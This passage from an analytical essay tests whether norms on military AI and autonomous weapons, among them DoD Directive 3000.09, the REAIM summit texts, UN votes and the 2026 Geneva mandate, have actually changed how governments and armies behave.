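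The five tests therefore probably miss some of a norm's influence, especially when the norm has succeeded completely. A minister who finds attacking a hospital unthinkable will never weigh the consequences, leave a record of her doubts or need an excuse. Researchers can detect some of this influence by examining what officials wanted before the norm spread. If the same ministry was planning such attacks ten years earlier, and neither its enemies nor its technology has changed much since, the norm may well explain its present lack of interest.

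## What does the record on military AI show?

Governments have written norms for military AI since 2012, but most of those norms call for little that armed forces wouldn't do anyway. The United States began with rules for its own autonomous weapons. Since then, dozens of countries have endorsed a declaration, and governments have held three summits, yearly UN votes and the talks in Geneva. Judging whether any of this changed how armies behave requires knowing what the same governments have built and used, which is much harder to find out.

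### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The oldest of these norms is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The first version, issued on 21 November 2012, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two rounds of senior approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, did not need the senior approvals. Neither did supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attack, provided that they did not select people as targets. The directive did not ban defensive systems that selected people, but it required the approvals for them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior review, except for the check that the weapon was lawful.

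A 2017 amendment updated only job titles and references. The next version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), kept the phrase about human judgment and added requirements. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles, one of which requires that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or mission, the weapon needs senior approval again. The 2023 version also widened the exemption from senior review to cover supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed ships, as long as they fire at equipment.

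Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits. When it was released, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version still allowed waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the revision by a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Many people still assume that the directive requires one, meaning a person who approves each attack. The "appropriate" level of judgment can vary. For a missile battery that defends a ship, it might mean deciding when to turn the battery on. The directive also doesn't cover systems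 that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets to an officer.

### A review that nobody triggered

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. For most of its first decade, it had no weapons to review. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process.

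This has at least two possible explanations. The directive may have been a deterrent, because an office could avoid a demanding review by having a person choose the targets. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", which makes that plausible. Or the technology may have been too immature for anyone to want such a weapon, in which case complying for ten years required little restraint. I lean towards the second explanation for the early years, but both probably played a part.

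More recent evidence is missing because the Pentagon withholds it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) indicates that little had changed by June 2026. Congress has sought more information through a section of the 2026 defence act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which could at least reveal how often officials skip the review.

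The directive has survived changes of government better, passing from Barack Obama to Donald Trump to Joe Biden with its main requirement intact. Trump's second administration is a harder test. On 5 June 2026 he signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, DefenseScoop reports, reversed several of Biden's oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Pentagon must now also review the directive every year to keep pace with AI. In January, the Pentagon had already told its officials to insist on "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that order implied that earlier restraints would be reassessed.

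The 90 days ended on 3 September. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still wrote in *Winning by the Rules* that weapons had to pass the senior review before development and before fielding.

Wood and Hamilton also explain why the review requirement is becoming harder to follow. Armies want to retrain a weapon's AI on fresh battlefield data, but testing a new version can take longer than developing the next one. An army is at a real disadvantage if its drones can't recognise new camouflage because officials are still checking an earlier version of the software. Wood and Hamilton want to keep the review but run it alongside development, with legal and operational advisers placed inside defence companies. If the Pentagon keeps the two senior approvals despite such delays, that will be much better evidence that the norm matters than anything from its first ten years.

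However, the Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that would probably resist limits on autonomy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 set deadlines for creating the command, which Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before. The target is for it to begin operating by October 2027. The plan breaks no rule, since the directive permits autonomous weapons. But Legro found that in the Second World War each armed service resisted limits on what it had been built to do, and this command would be built for autonomous warfare.

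### From one country's policy to a declaration

In February 2023 the United States offered other governments a similar set of commitments, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will check that new military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States but not China or Russia.

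Nearly everything in the declaration was already American policy, so the United States, which wrote it, had to change almost nothing to comply. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the declaration had little depth for the United States. It may have been deeper for smaller countries that had to create a process for reviewing military AI, and evidence of what those countries did afterwards would be more informative than the list of signatures. The February version included a provision that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November omitted it.

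The declaration appeared at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Each REAIM summit has ended with a non-binding text that governments may endorse.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | About 60 of more than 90 present | Yes | No |
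| **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026** | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

The text from The Hague was a general call to action. Seoul's "blueprint" was more specific and included the principle on nuclear weapons that the Political Declaration had dropped. China did not endorse the blueprint, but two months later Xi joined Biden in a narrower statement on AI and nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories.

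Support fell as the texts became more concrete, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Some delegates in A Coruña were reportedly uneasy about endorsing detailed policies, even ones that weren't legally binding. But strained relations between Washington and its European allies also reportedly made some countries hesitate, so the principles' demands may not explain all of the fall from about 60 countries to 35. Ukraine signed even though it was fighting a war in which it relied heavily on drones, and had more to lose from a real limit than most of the other 34 signatories. The principles may have been loose enough for it to accept.

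### Who changed sides at the United Nations?

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Member states vote on it first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member, and normally vote again in the full Assembly some weeks later. The committee's votes are the easiest to compare across all four years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted against |
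|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| **2024** | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| **2025** | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| **2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change is that the United States voted for the resolution under Biden and against it under Trump. Israel and North Korea moved from abstaining in 2023 to opposing it, while India stopped voting against it. The 2026 figures come from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

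The resolutions also changed, which makes the American switch harder to interpret. In 2023 the text mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York. By October 2026 it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". A government could consistently support a report on governments' views but oppose negotiations. Still, the new administration probably explains most of the American switch, because the 2025 text went only modestly further than the 2024 text.

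A vote for this resolution commits a state to very little. The word "instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and some of the 163 states that voted for it would accept only guidelines. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That count is a better measure of support for a treaty, though it also relies on what states say.

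### What the Geneva talks decided

On 21 November, three weeks after the vote, the convention's 128 parties agreed in Geneva on the two-year mandate to develop international rules. A group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the parties will choose only after that between a binding protocol (a treaty added to the convention) and a non-binding framework.

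The best evidence from Geneva is how the mandate changed between the first proposal and the final text. According to Løvold, the seven countries that led the push for a treaty proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of two years but still aimed for a "draft protocol". The final mandate kept the two years but dropped the draft protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, adds that the experts, like the conference, must work "by consensus".

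The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence interests. Most other governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

American and Russian officials resisted a protocol until past four in the morning, which suggests that they expected a binding rule to restrict them, or at least to embarrass them. It does not show that they would have obeyed the rule. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, quotes a diplomat who said that the military powers had "managed to impose many obstacles" but that a protocol "remains a possibility". The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003, so the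 possibility may be slim.

China's position shows how much the effect of a ban depends on how the weapons are defined. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. But a paper it submitted that year described such weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that keep learning in ways people don't expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China could support the ban and give up almost nothing.

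### What armies have used

Reports of autonomous weapons in recent wars are common, but many describe weapons that are not autonomous. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. A person steers most military drones and decides when they strike, so the number of drones in a war is poor evidence of how many choose their own targets. Showing that a weapon was autonomous in the Red Cross's sense requires evidence of what its software did in a particular attack, and the wreckage seldom provides it.

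In the best-known early case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied to the Libyan government had used Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that the drones could attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not say clearly that they had done so on that occasion or that they had killed anyone. STM's chief executive said the drone could not choose and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

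In Ukraine, the pressure to hand decisions to machines comes mostly from jamming. A pilot loses the radio link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone still needs steering, and the drone misses. Engineers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Under the American directive, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, searches for targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but it also had captured drones to examine.

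This is close to a test of whether armies follow a norm when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and the result is mixed. Both armies gave up human control over a drone's final approach, where keeping it meant that most drones missed. Ukraine appears to have kept a person choosing the target in most attacks. That may be because of a norm. It may also be because the software still can't reliably tell a Ukrainian vehicle from a Russian one, and Ukraine wants to avoid hitting its own forces. If recognition improves and Ukrainian commanders still insist on choosing each target, the norm will look much stronger.

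Israel's war in Gaza raised a different problem, which is that a person can approve a strike with very little scrutiny. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that at one stage Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that its systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must check each target independently.

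Lavender did not fire weapons, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition or the American one, and a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover it. If the officers' account is right, the army formally followed the norm that a person should approve each strike but defeated most of its purpose. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people named would be wrongly marked, and a 20-second check is too short to find them.

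The United States has also used AI on a large scale. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions AI-powered systems in the operations in Venezuela and Iran. American officials say people make the final decision to strike. As with Israel, outsiders can't check how long those people take to decide or how often they reject the software's suggestions.

STM and the Israeli army each insisted that a human decides. These denials help to show, by Finnemore and Sikkink's method, that the norm exists. But no government is known to have punished another for breaking it. The UN panel complained that sending the Turkish drones to Libya violated an arms embargo, and the same complaint would have applied to rifles.

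### Does public opposition survive a rival's arsenal?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often appeal to public opinion, partly because of the Martens Clause. The clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, keeps people protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners argue that if the public finds autonomous weapons abhorrent, the clause may already forbid them. A 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% opposed such weapons.

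Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's policy, doubted that this opposition was as firm as it looked, because surveys had asked about the weapons without any context. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments he ran on Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any difference in the groups' answers should come from the wording rather than from who is in each group.

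In one experiment, people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. In the other, respondents were much more willing for the weapons to be used when they would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that nobody should make confident claims about the public conscience on a technology most people have never seen.

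These experiments apply the costly-compliance test to citizens. Many people who dislike a weapon in the abstract accept it when refusing it seems to put their own side at a disadvantage, as the government of B did in the example of relative gains. But the respondents were all American, and their answers had no consequences for them. Ukrainian or Swiss respondents might react differently to the mention of a rival.

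Later work suggests that accuracy matters too. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues gave a large sample of Americans different information about autonomous weapons to test whether their opposition came from concern about accidents, accountability, or the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that the weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. The researchers found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. This is a problem for the Red Cross, because its dignity argument is the one that would still hold if the weapons worked perfectly.

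Public support for a treaty on AI weapons is compatible with Horowitz's findings. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI weapons, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control their use. Løvold reports similarly strong support in France and Germany. Horowitz's respondents were reacting to a world in which others were already building the weapons, whereas a treaty would bind rivals too. People can consistently want a treaty and also want their country to build the weapons if there isn't one.

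Public opinion is also a poor guide to what states do. Britain, France and Germany proposed a mandate in Geneva that left open whether the rules would bind anyone, although large majorities of their citizens apparently wanted a treaty. Voters rarely choose a government for its policy on autonomous weapons, and they can't object to a use they never hear about. In Russia and China, they have little chance of removing a government that ignores them. The experiments can still show how much freedom public opinion leaves leaders. An elected government that wanted to abandon restraint could probably win over many opponents by pointing to a rival's weapons, whether or not the rival had built as many as claimed.

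### The norms against the five tests

The last row of the table covers the unwritten norm that a person should approve each lethal strike. "Missing" means that there is no public evidence relevant to the test.

| Norm | Kept when costly? | Private records? | Survived a change of government? | Do violators hide it or make excuses? | Do others punish violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Missing: nobody triggered the full review for about a decade, and later reviews are secret | Missing | Yes, until the rewrite that Trump ordered in 2026 | Missing | Congress asks about waivers; no penalty known |
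| **Political Declaration** | Missing | Missing | Unclear: its American author has since rejected similar texts | Missing | None known |
| **REAIM texts** | Missing | Missing | Not in the United States, which signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026 | Missing | None known |
| **UN resolutions and Geneva mandate** | Not yet testable, because they limit no weapon | Missing | Not in the United States, which changed its vote | Not yet testable | Not yet testable |
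| **A person approves each strike** | Mixed: armies in Ukraine automated the final approach, but mostly seem to keep the choice of target | A little: Israeli officers described very brief approvals | Missing | Yes: STM and the Israeli army both said that people decide | None known |
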